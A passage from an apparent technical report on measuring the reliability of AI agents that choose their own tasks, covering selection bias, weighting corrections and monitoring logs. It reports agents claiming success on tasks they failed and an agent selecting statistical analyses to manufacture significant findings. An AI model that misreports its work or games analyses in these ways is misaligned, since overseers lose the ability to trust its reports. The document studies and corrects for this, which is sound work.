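The figures for declined bugs follow from the other two columns. Coverage is 22%, and observed reliability is about 10 points above full-set reliability. The filter nearly doubled the agent's success rate, but it excluded 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent could sometimes fix.

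The filter also overestimated the chance of success on the bugs it accepted. It gave each one at least a 50% chance, but only 21% of attempts succeeded. Cambronero and colleagues note that the filter's probabilities need not be calibrated as long as they rank the bugs usefully.

It is less clear whether those failures fell on harder bugs. The only measure of difficulty was the agent's own success rate, so the comparison would be circular. The filter also favored detailed reports, with accepted reports averaging 1,239 characters and declined ones 772. Some declined bugs may therefore have been easy to fix but poorly described.

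A second filter examined the finished patches. With both filters at their strictest and the repair agent unchanged, the success rate rose to 53%, but only 12 bugs still had a patch. A developer who saw only those patches might think the agent fixes about half the bugs it attempts, when the true figure is 11%.

### Open mathematical problems

A missing count of attempts matters especially for open problems in mathematics, because most attempts fail and a single success can make the news. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on this bias: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Its own test avoids this bias because people chose the 68 problems in advance. All were open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and five AI systems had a budget of $300 for each one.

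Other records range from fixed lists of problems to collections of successes. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) covers a campaign in which an AI system went through 700 open Erdős problems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) tested an agent on problems that came mostly from mathematicians in Zurich. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted answers to First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians had prepared as a test. At the other extreme, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects open problems from papers written with AI assistance, and in August OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems. The next table also includes the 87 conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose for itself in Khaitan and colleagues' study.

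| Record | Problems attempted | Who chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | People, in advance | GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, the other four systems none |
| Campaign on Erdős problems | 700 | People, by listing them as open | 13 addressed, 5 of them with seemingly new solutions |
| *ProofCouncil* | 33 | Mostly mathematicians | Two of the answers solved easier versions of the problems |
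| First Proof | 10 | Mathematicians | OpenAI believed at least 5 answers were probably correct |
| Khaitan and colleagues | 87 | The model | 9 solved |
| OpenAI's ten problems | Unknown | OpenAI | 10 solved |
| *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* | Unknown | Mostly unknown | 717 problems in papers, at most 521 fully resolved |

At most 73% of the problems in the last row were fully resolved, which could still be more than 20 times GPT-6 Astra's score on the fixed list. The two figures measure different things, because people seldom write papers about failed attempts. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* treats its collection as evidence about the kinds of claims people make. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of its ten solutions, but didn't report how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

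An open problem isn't necessarily hard. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one early Erdős problem that AI solved had appeared in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and another was a minor problem solved with known methods. A campaign that works through a list of open problems and reports the ones it solves is likely to report easy ones like these first.

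The model that chose its own conjectures solved 10% of them, while a newer model solved 3% of the problems on a list that people chose. We would expect a difference in this direction if choosing helps, but the problems came from different fields and the attempts had different budgets. A fairer test would have a model choose from the 68 Erdős problems and then attempt all of them.

An attempt can also succeed at something other than the original task. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that a staff member had asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude failed, but it improved a known result on a related problem. A list of achievements would include the improvement but omit the failure.

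### Failures recorded as successes

A log can include every task and still be wrong about which ones failed. OpenAI at first thought its answer to First Proof's second problem was probably correct, but changed its mind after mathematicians commented on it. In ordinary work, there may be nobody to check the answers.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report failed tasks as completed. The main data are 9,876 customer service conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with agents from eight model families. The benchmark checks its database at the end of each conversation to see whether the agent made the right changes. Advani counted a failure as a false success if the agent's last message said it had done the job.

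| Area | Conversations | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

The paper's introduction gives a range of 44% to 52% for airline and retail together. In those two areas, only the agent can change the database. In telecom, the simulated user can also check things, such as whether a phone is working again. This may explain why false successes are so rare there, since the user can say if the phone still doesn't work. But telecom is the only area of this kind in the benchmark, and it differs in other ways too.

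The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Five language models that read the conversations were only slightly better than chance at separating false successes from real ones, with AUROCs of at most 0.64. A simple program trained on the wording of the conversations reached 0.83.

Advani found that false claims of success varied with task difficulty in a different benchmark, AppWorld, where coding agents use simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Among failures in which the agent explicitly reported a result, the share claiming success fell from 88% at the easiest level to 76% at the middle level and 70% at the hardest. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and no comparable breakdown exists for the customer service tasks.

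If this pattern holds elsewhere, a log based on agents' own reports will miss a larger share of the failures on easy tasks. The failures it does contain will then look more concentrated on hard tasks than they really are:

recorded ratio of hard to easy failures = true ratio × (1 − false-success share on hard tasks) / (1 − false-success share on easy tasks)

With AppWorld's figures for the hardest and easiest levels, the recorded ratio is about 2.5 times the true one. The next table applies those figures to the agent described earlier, which attempted 50 easy tasks and 25 hard ones.

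| Tasks attempted | Successes predicted | Actual successes | Recorded successes | Actual failures | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 45 | 45 | 49.4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 25 hard | 20 | 7.5 | 19.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 |
| All 75 | 65 | 52.5 | 69.2 | 22.5 | 5.8 |

Hard tasks account for 78% of actual failures but 90% of recorded ones. If false successes made up the same share of failures on easy and hard tasks, the log would still undercount failures, but the share from hard tasks would be correct.

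The same errors also hide the agent's overconfidence. The log records 69 successes where the agent predicted 65, so the agent looks slightly underconfident. On hard tasks, the logged results match the agent's predictions almost exactly, even though it had 12.5 unpredicted failures there. An analyst could therefore find that recorded failures cluster on hard tasks and still wrongly conclude that the agent had judged those tasks well.

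## Methods for estimating reliability when the agent chose the tasks

In the 100-task example from the theory, the agent attempts 75 tasks and declines 25. On average it succeeds on 52.5 of the 75, so its observed reliability is 70%. The record has no results for the declined tasks, but an analyst can still set bounds on the agent's reliability across all 100 tasks.

Suppose an agent declines 25 of every 100 tasks and succeeds on 70% of those it attempts. Its reliability on the full set would be 52.5% if it would have failed every declined task, and 77.5% if it would have succeeded on all of them. The width of this range equals the share of tasks declined, so a longer record doesn't narrow it if the agent keeps declining the same share.

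At low coverage, the limits do very little to narrow the range of possible reliability. The bug filter that Cambronero and colleagues tested had 22% coverage and 21% observed reliability, so its limits run from 5% to 83%.

The range narrows if we assume the agent would do no better on the tasks it declined than on those it took. In the 100-task example, its reliability on all 100 tasks would then be at most 70%. This assumption is reasonable when the agent chooses tasks by estimating how likely it is to succeed, and its estimates rank tasks better than chance. It is less safe when the agent declines tasks for other reasons, such as a poor description or low pay, because some of those tasks may be easy.

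### Assigning some declined tasks at random

A better solution is to collect some of the missing results. Suppose the analyst picks 5 of the 25 declined tasks at random and has the agent attempt them. Each of the five represents five declined tasks, so its result counts five times. If the agent succeeds on 30% of them, which is 1.5 tasks on average, the estimate is:

(52.5 + 5 × 1.5) / 100 = 60%

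This is the agent's true full-set reliability in the example. The estimate is right on average, but any one sample of five can be well off. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 5 points:

0.25 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 5) = 0.051

A sample of five declined tasks must contain a whole number of successes, so the estimate is 57.5% with one success and 62.5% with two. With one success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 70%, which isn't much narrower than the range with no data on the declined tasks. Pooling the samples from ten batches of 100 tasks gives the analyst results for 50 declined tasks and reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

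These figures cover only the uncertainty about the declined tasks. In a single batch, chance variation in results on the 75 attempted tasks adds a standard error of about 3 points, which brings the total to 6 points.

The analyst has to pick the five tasks at random. An agent told to take five more tasks would probably choose the ones closest to its threshold, and its success rate on those would be weak evidence of how it would do on the other 20.

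### Weighting by the chance of selection

This calculation is a case of inverse-probability weighting, which gives each result a weight of one divided by the task's selection probability:

estimated full-set reliability = (1 / N) × sum over attempted tasks of (result / selection probability)

N is the number of tasks on offer, and the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The 75 tasks the agent chose were certain to enter the record, so each has a weight of 1. Each declined task had a 20% chance of entering it, so the five that did each have a weight of 5. A declined task appears in one record out of five on average and counts five times when it appears, so on average it counts once, the same as a chosen task.

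The method works only if every task on offer has some chance of being attempted. An agent with a fixed threshold and stable self-estimates fails this condition, because it would decline the same 25 tasks every time. Those tasks have a selection probability of zero, so there are no results from them to weight. Random assignment solves the problem by giving them a nonzero probability of being attempted.

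Very small probabilities cause trouble too. If a task has a 1% chance of being attempted, its result counts 100 times, so in a pool of 100 tasks a single lucky success raises the estimate by 100 percentage points. Analysts can check for this with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the example this is 100² / 200, or 50, so the 80 results are about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones. A minimum selection probability limits the weights. If every declined task has at least a 5% chance of assignment, no weight can exceed 20. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to decide when to ask a user for clarification, adds a random draw to the agent's guided choices partly for this reason, and proves that the draw limits the weights.

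### Comparing agents that took different tasks

Success rates can also mislead when two agents choose different work. Suppose Agent A takes mostly easy tasks and Agent B mostly hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Success | Hard tasks | Success | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 95% | 20 | 50% | 86% |
| Agent B | 20 | 97% | 80 | 60% | 67% |

A's overall rate is 19 points higher, although B does better on both easy and hard tasks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Standardization removes it by applying each agent's success rates to the same mix of tasks:

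standardized success rate = sum over difficulty levels of (share of tasks at that level × success rate at that level)

On an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, B leads 78.5% to 72.5%. The lead shrinks to 3.6 points if 80% of the tasks are easy and grows to 8.4 if 80% are hard. If one agent were better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, the mix would also determine which agent came out ahead, so the analyst should choose the mix before looking at the results. The natural choice for estimating full-set reliability is the mix of tasks on offer.

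Standardizing increases the uncertainty because it gives more weight to the small groups. A's 50% on hard tasks comes from only 20 attempts but gets half the weight in its standardized rate. With these sample sizes, B's 6-point lead has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With ten times as many tasks, the standard error would be about 2 points.

The method also assumes that, within each level, the tasks an agent took are like the ones it did not take. Suppose B chose its 80 hard tasks from 160 and would have succeeded on only 30% of the others. Its success rate on all 160 would be 45%, which would make its standardized rate 71%. If A got its hard tasks at random, A would then have the higher standardized rate. Finer difficulty levels reduce this problem but leave fewer tasks in each group.

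### Modeling the choice itself

An agent may decline a task for a reason that no difficulty grade captures, such as an unfamiliar file format. The economist James Heckman developed a model for this kind of hidden selection in the 1970s. A classic use is estimating the wages people could earn when the data include wages only for those who chose to work.

Applied to agents, the model has two equations. In the first, the agent attempts a task if a score based on known features, plus a hidden factor, is above zero. In the second, success depends on known features plus another hidden factor. If the two hidden factors are correlated, the agent does better or worse on the tasks it takes than their known features predict. The average result on attempted tasks is then:

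average result = prediction from known features + c × λ

Here c measures how strongly the hidden reasons for choosing a task are related to success. λ measures how selective the agent was, and is zero when the agent attempts everything. If the agent attempts a share Φ(a) of similar tasks, then λ = φ(a) / Φ(a), where φ and Φ are the bell-curve functions from the theory.

The analyst first uses all offers, including declined ones, to estimate the chance that the agent attempts each task, and calculates λ from that chance. The analyst then uses the attempted tasks to estimate c together with the effects of the known features. Setting λ to zero gives the success rate the agent would have if it attempted every task.

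To separate c from the effects of difficulty, the analyst needs something that affects whether the agent takes a task but not whether it succeeds. Queue length might qualify, since an agent with little else to do may accept work that it would otherwise decline. Suppose the same kind of hard task arrives at quiet and busy times:

| Queue | Tasks attempted | λ | Success on attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
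| Short | 90% | 0.20 | 43% |
| Long | 30% | 1.16 | 57% |

The tasks are alike, so in the model the 14-point difference comes from the agent being choosier when the queue is long. Dividing 14 points by the difference in λ gives a c of about 14.5 points. The success rate with no selection is then 43% minus 0.20 × 14.5 points, or about 40%.

If queue length never varied, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumption that the hidden factors follow bell curves. Because λ is nearly linear over much of its range, its effect would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effect of difficulty. Variation in queue length helps most when the agent sometimes attempts nearly every task, because the model then has to extrapolate less.

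Comparing tasks offered during long and short queues can also give wrong results. If a long queue makes an agent rush, it affects success as well as choice. If busy periods bring harder tasks, the two groups of tasks aren't comparable. An operator could avoid the second problem by randomly varying how many other tasks an agent sees. But an operator who can do that can usually assign the agent a random sample of the tasks it declined, which requires fewer assumptions. Heckman's model is therefore most useful for old records, if they include the declined offers.

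### Weighting when a cause of selection is missing

Researchers have tested several of these corrections in AI evaluation, though not on agents choosing tasks. One test used a gap of known size. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, then gave them the same problems with one intermediate value changed, to see how often they would answer the changed version correctly. Some evaluations of models' reasoning count only problems that a model first answered correctly, so Pan and Pan measured how this filter affects the result.

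GLM-5.3 correctly answered 50.7% of the changed versions of 1,000 problems. On the 515 problems it had solved in their original form, it correctly answered 58.1% of the changed versions, 7.4 points higher. Pan and Pan tried to recover the 50.7% using only those 515 problems. They used each problem's number of steps to estimate its chance of being solved in its original form, and weighted the results accordingly.

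| Method | Estimate | Gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.1% | – |
| Weights from a smooth curve fitted to the number of steps | 56.4% | 23% |
| Weights calculated separately for each number of steps | 55.5% | 34% |
| True rate on all 1,000 problems | 50.7% | – |

The second set of weights is equivalent to standardizing by number of steps, so it also tests standardization. Both methods left most of the gap, because the filter also selected among problems of the same length. Among seven-step problems, for example, GLM-5.3 correctly answered 32% of all changed versions but 40% of those that passed the filter. The number of steps was also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since the model did better on changed problems with 11 steps than on those with 3 to 8. Pan and Pan could not determine what caused the rest of the gap.

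With the smooth curve, no weight was above 4 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515, so the usual warning sign was absent. A large effective sample size shows that the weights are stable, but not that they account for everything that affected selection.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting heart conditions from electrocardiograms, includes an even clearer example, a simulation in which testing depended on a recorded input and a second factor. Weighting by the recorded input alone made no difference, but weighting by both restored better-than-chance predictions.

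When an agent chooses its own tasks, the missing factor may be its estimate of its chance of success. Two tasks can have the same difficulty grade while the agent gives itself an 80% chance on one and 30% on the other, and it chooses by those estimates. If the log includes the estimates, the analyst can compare attempted and declined tasks with similar ones. But if the agent attempts every task above a strict threshold and none below it, there are no such pairs to compare.

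### Correction from logged probabilities

Weighting should work better when a system records the selection probabilities than when the analyst has to guess them. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on research agents, which search for documents and write reports. An agent that first finds evidence for a claim may look for more of the same and stop before it finds evidence against it. The researchers wanted to use the few documents an agent had opened to estimate the average direction of the evidence in a fixed pool of documents, on a scale from −1 to 1.

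The CESS method first predicts every document's score from information available before the search. It then corrects the average prediction using the errors on the documents the agent opened, weighted by the chance that the agent would open each document and the chance that the search would last that long.

In the 100-task example, suppose the analyst predicts a 40% success rate on each of the 25 declined tasks, or 10 successes. On the five tasks assigned at random, the prediction is 2 successes, but the agent averages 1.5. Multiplying the error of −0.5 by five lowers the predicted total from 10 to 7.5, which gives the correct overall estimate of 60%. As long as the selection probabilities are right, the result is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Good predictions also reduce the effect of chance.

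The weighted correction was unstable with so few documents per search, so CESS applies only part of it, a form of shrinkage toward the prediction. The table shows each method's average error on 200 medical review questions, with four documents opened per search, and on 36 debate topics, with a publicly available agent and two documents per search.

| Method | Medical reviews | Debate topics |
|---|---|---|
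| Average of opened documents, no correction | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Weighting alone | 0.188 | – |
| Prediction plus full weighted correction | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on the medical reviews and by 60.1% on the debate topics. Most of the reduction on the debate topics came from the prediction, which had an error of 0.240 without using any of the opened documents. On the medical reviews, weighting alone had a larger error than no correction. Correct weights remove bias on average, but with four documents the added noise outweighed the benefit. An analyst with only a few randomly assigned tasks could have the same problem.

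CESS also needs every document to have some chance of selection. When the researchers made selection deterministic in a simulation, an average of only 3.6% of the documents could be selected. They then reported a range instead of a single estimate, using the same reasoning that gives 52.5% to 77.5% for the 100 tasks. The ranges contained the true value in all 16,000 cases, but this is a weak test because, with so few documents selectable, the ranges covered nearly the whole scale.

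Xiao and colleagues prove that an estimate designed to be the same under every search policy can't measure the effect of changing the policy. Similarly, if an agent becomes more cautious but its abilities don't change, a perfect correction should give the same full-set reliability as before. To learn whether the caution was worthwhile, an operator has to compare what the agent got done under each policy, ideally by assigning the policies at random.

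The researchers could record the probabilities because they replaced the agent's search tool by one that sampled documents with known probabilities. An agent that claims a task from a list produces no such probability.

### Replaying the choice

An analyst may be able to estimate the missing probability by running the agent again. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, did this with agents that choose which statistical analysis to report. They gave a GPT-6-Luna agent simulated data on an employment program that had no effect, and asked for a "compelling, defensible finding". The agent reported an effect significant at the 5% level in 97 of 99 datasets (98%). If it had fixed its analysis in advance, this should have happened about 5% of the time.

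To correct a result, they rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data. They sort the subsamples by whether the original analysis gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and count how often the agent chooses that analysis in each group. The p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there is no effect. The correction is:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × (chance of choosing the analysis when it looks at least this favorable / overall chance of choosing it)

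On real survey data, the agent reported that countries with more immigrants had less support for government help for the unemployed (p = 0.012). When rerun, it chose the same analysis for 79 of 500 subsamples where the result looked at least as favorable and 32 of 500 where it didn't. The resulting multiplier of 2.4 raised the p-value to 0.030. Selection was much stronger in the simulated data, where the median multiplier was 19.

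With 640 reruns per dataset, the correction reduced the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but the corrected test also missed more real effects. When the researchers added a modest effect to the data, a test chosen in advance detected it 79% of the time, while the corrected test, using 240 reruns, detected it 49.5% of the time. In 19 of the 99 datasets without an effect, the agent did not choose the original analysis in any rerun, so there was no corrected estimate.

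The correction also assumes that the agent selects in a similar way on small and large samples and accurately reports which analysis it ran. The correction doesn't detect coding errors or account for a person who keeps revising the request until the result looks good.

Replaying an agent's choice should take less computation when it is choosing a task than when it is choosing an analysis. In some of Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it, whereas deciding whether to take a task is usually much quicker than doing it. An analyst could offer the same task to 100 fresh copies of an agent, count how many accept, and stop them before they start work. If 20 accept, the task's selection probability is about 20%, and its result gets a weight of 5.

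Replaying can't replace random assignment for tasks that no copy accepts. A copy may also accept a task because it happened to think of a good approach, and would then do better than the copies that declined. Giving the accepted task to another fresh copy would remove this advantage.

### Choosing the best agent from the record

A record can also mislead an operator who uses it to pick the best of several agents or configurations, because the highest score is probably partly luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction called SIREN for people who tune a model's instructions on test questions. SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a fresh set of questions in two, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to measure performance. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, the winner's own score could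 be too optimistic, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

SIREN's guarantees don't cover the search that produced the shortlist. Its estimate may also differ from the winner's success rate. In the main experiments, a candidate that scored 80% got 1.22 times the weight of one that scored 60%, so the estimate was close to a simple average over the shortlist.

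An operator could split each agent's record in the same way, using half the tasks to choose an agent and the other half to estimate its success rate. This removes the upward bias that comes from using the same results for both. It doesn't correct for the agent's own choice of tasks, because both halves contain only tasks the agent agreed to take.

### A monitoring scheme

Most of these methods fail without a record of what the agent declined, so monitoring has to start with offers instead of attempts. For each offer, the log should include:

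- the task, with a difficulty grade set before anyone sees the result
- the agent's self-estimate, including for tasks it goes on to decline
- whether the agent chose the task, declined it or got it by random assignment, and the probability of that assignment
- how the task ended, with abandoned and handed-over tasks counted as attempts
- the model version, instructions, and any rewards or penalties in force

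Offers are harder to define when the agent picks from a task list, because it may pass over a task without declining it. The log could save the list each time the agent picks. A task that is still unclaimed after a set deadline would then count as declined.

Evaluators should verify success independently of the agent's own report, since agents sometimes report failed tasks as completed. Weighting can make such errors worse. One false success on a task with a weight of 5 counts as five successes in the estimate.

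The next table shows a hypothetical monthly report for the agent in the 100-task example, now offered 1,000 tasks a month. In March it attempts tasks that it rates at 70% or more. In April it raises that threshold to 85% because of a new penalty for failure. Each month the operator assigns it 50 of the declined tasks at random.

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage by choice | 75% | 50% |
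| Success on chosen tasks | 70% | 90% |
| Successes on chosen tasks | 525 | 450 |
| Success on the random slice | 30% | 30% |
| Estimated full-set reliability | 60% | 60% |
| Standard error from the random slice | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| Promised minus actual, easy chosen tasks | 0 points | 0 points |
| Promised minus actual, hard chosen tasks | 50 points | None chosen |
| Promised minus actual, random slice | 0 points | 25 points |

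The agent had a higher success rate in April but completed 75 fewer of its chosen tasks. It also failed 175 fewer, so whether April was better depends on how bad a failure is.

The last three rows show overconfidence moving from the chosen tasks in March to the random slice in April. In April, the tasks the agent declines include those it rates at 80% but succeeds on only 30% of the time. An operator who saw only the chosen tasks might conclude that the agent had learned to judge hard tasks, and might then remove the penalty.

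Gaps by difficulty are meaningful only if there are enough tasks. With 25 hard tasks and a 30% success rate, the standard error is about 9 points. That sample is large enough to detect a 50-point gap, but the operator needs at least 100 tasks, and preferably about 200, to detect a 10-point gap reliably. Combining several months of data helps, provided that nothing important changed during that time.

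A change of model, instructions or incentives can make old corrections wrong. Suppose an agent declined 25 of every 100 tasks and succeeded on 30% of those when made to attempt them. After a change, it declines 50, and it would succeed on 60% of the additional 25. Its success rate on declined tasks is now 45%, so if the operator still uses 30%, the estimate of full-set reliability will be 7.5 points too low. The operator should start a new random slice after each change and temporarily make it larger to get an answer sooner.

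A fixed set of test tasks can give an earlier warning. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways to choose a small set, including choosing at random, choosing evenly across difficulty levels and choosing only tasks that 30% to 70% of attempts pass. The last method is good for telling agents apart because it leaves out tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails. But an agent's success rate on the remaining tasks doesn't estimate its success rate at work. To estimate that, the operator needs a random sample of the tasks on offer, or a sample from each difficulty level with the results weighted to match the real mix of difficulty.

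If the agent reads a summary of its past results before choosing tasks, the summary can also show the corrected estimate instead of the raw success rate, so that the agent doesn't become overconfident because it chose selectively in the past.

### The cost of forcing declined tasks

Random assignment makes an agent attempt tasks that it expects to fail, and it often does fail them. In the example, 50 forced tasks produce about 35 failures. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, as in the contract experiment, the forced tasks lose $20 a month. If each failure loses $100, they lose about $3,500 a month.

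The number of forced tasks needed depends on the precision required:

forced tasks = (share declined)² × success rate × (1 − success rate) / (target standard error)²

If the agent declines a quarter of its tasks and succeeds on 30% of those when forced to attempt them, estimating full-set reliability with a standard error of 2 points takes about 33 forced tasks. Halving the standard error to 1 point takes four times as many, about 131. An operator who only wants to know whether full-set reliability is closer to 60% or 70% can stop early. Higher coverage also greatly reduces the number needed: if the agent declined only 10% of its tasks, about five forced tasks would be enough for a standard error of 2 points.

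If the agent objects to a task it declined, even a fresh copy may not do its best on it. The result would then measure the agent's performance under compulsion, which may be lower than its ability. That is the right figure to use if the operator plans to give the agent every task regardless of its preferences.

When a failure could do harm, the agent can attempt the task without its work taking effect. It could write a patch that nobody merges, or draft a reply to a customer while a person sends the real one. This avoids the harm, but it still takes computing time and an expert's time to grade the result. The method works better for a database change, which can be tested on a copy, than for a customer reply, because an unsent draft can't show how the customer would have responded.

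Some tasks are unsuitable even for this, such as a request the agent rightly refused as dangerous. The operator should leave those out of the random slice and accept a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose 10 of the 25 declined tasks are off limits, and the agent succeeds on 30% of a random sample of the other 15. Apart from sampling error, its full-set reliability is then between 57% and 67%. If the agent should never do those 10 tasks, they don't belong in the full set, and its reliability on the remaining 90 is about 63%. The operator should set the rule for excluding tasks before seeing the results, because otherwise it would be tempting to exclude the ones the agent failed.
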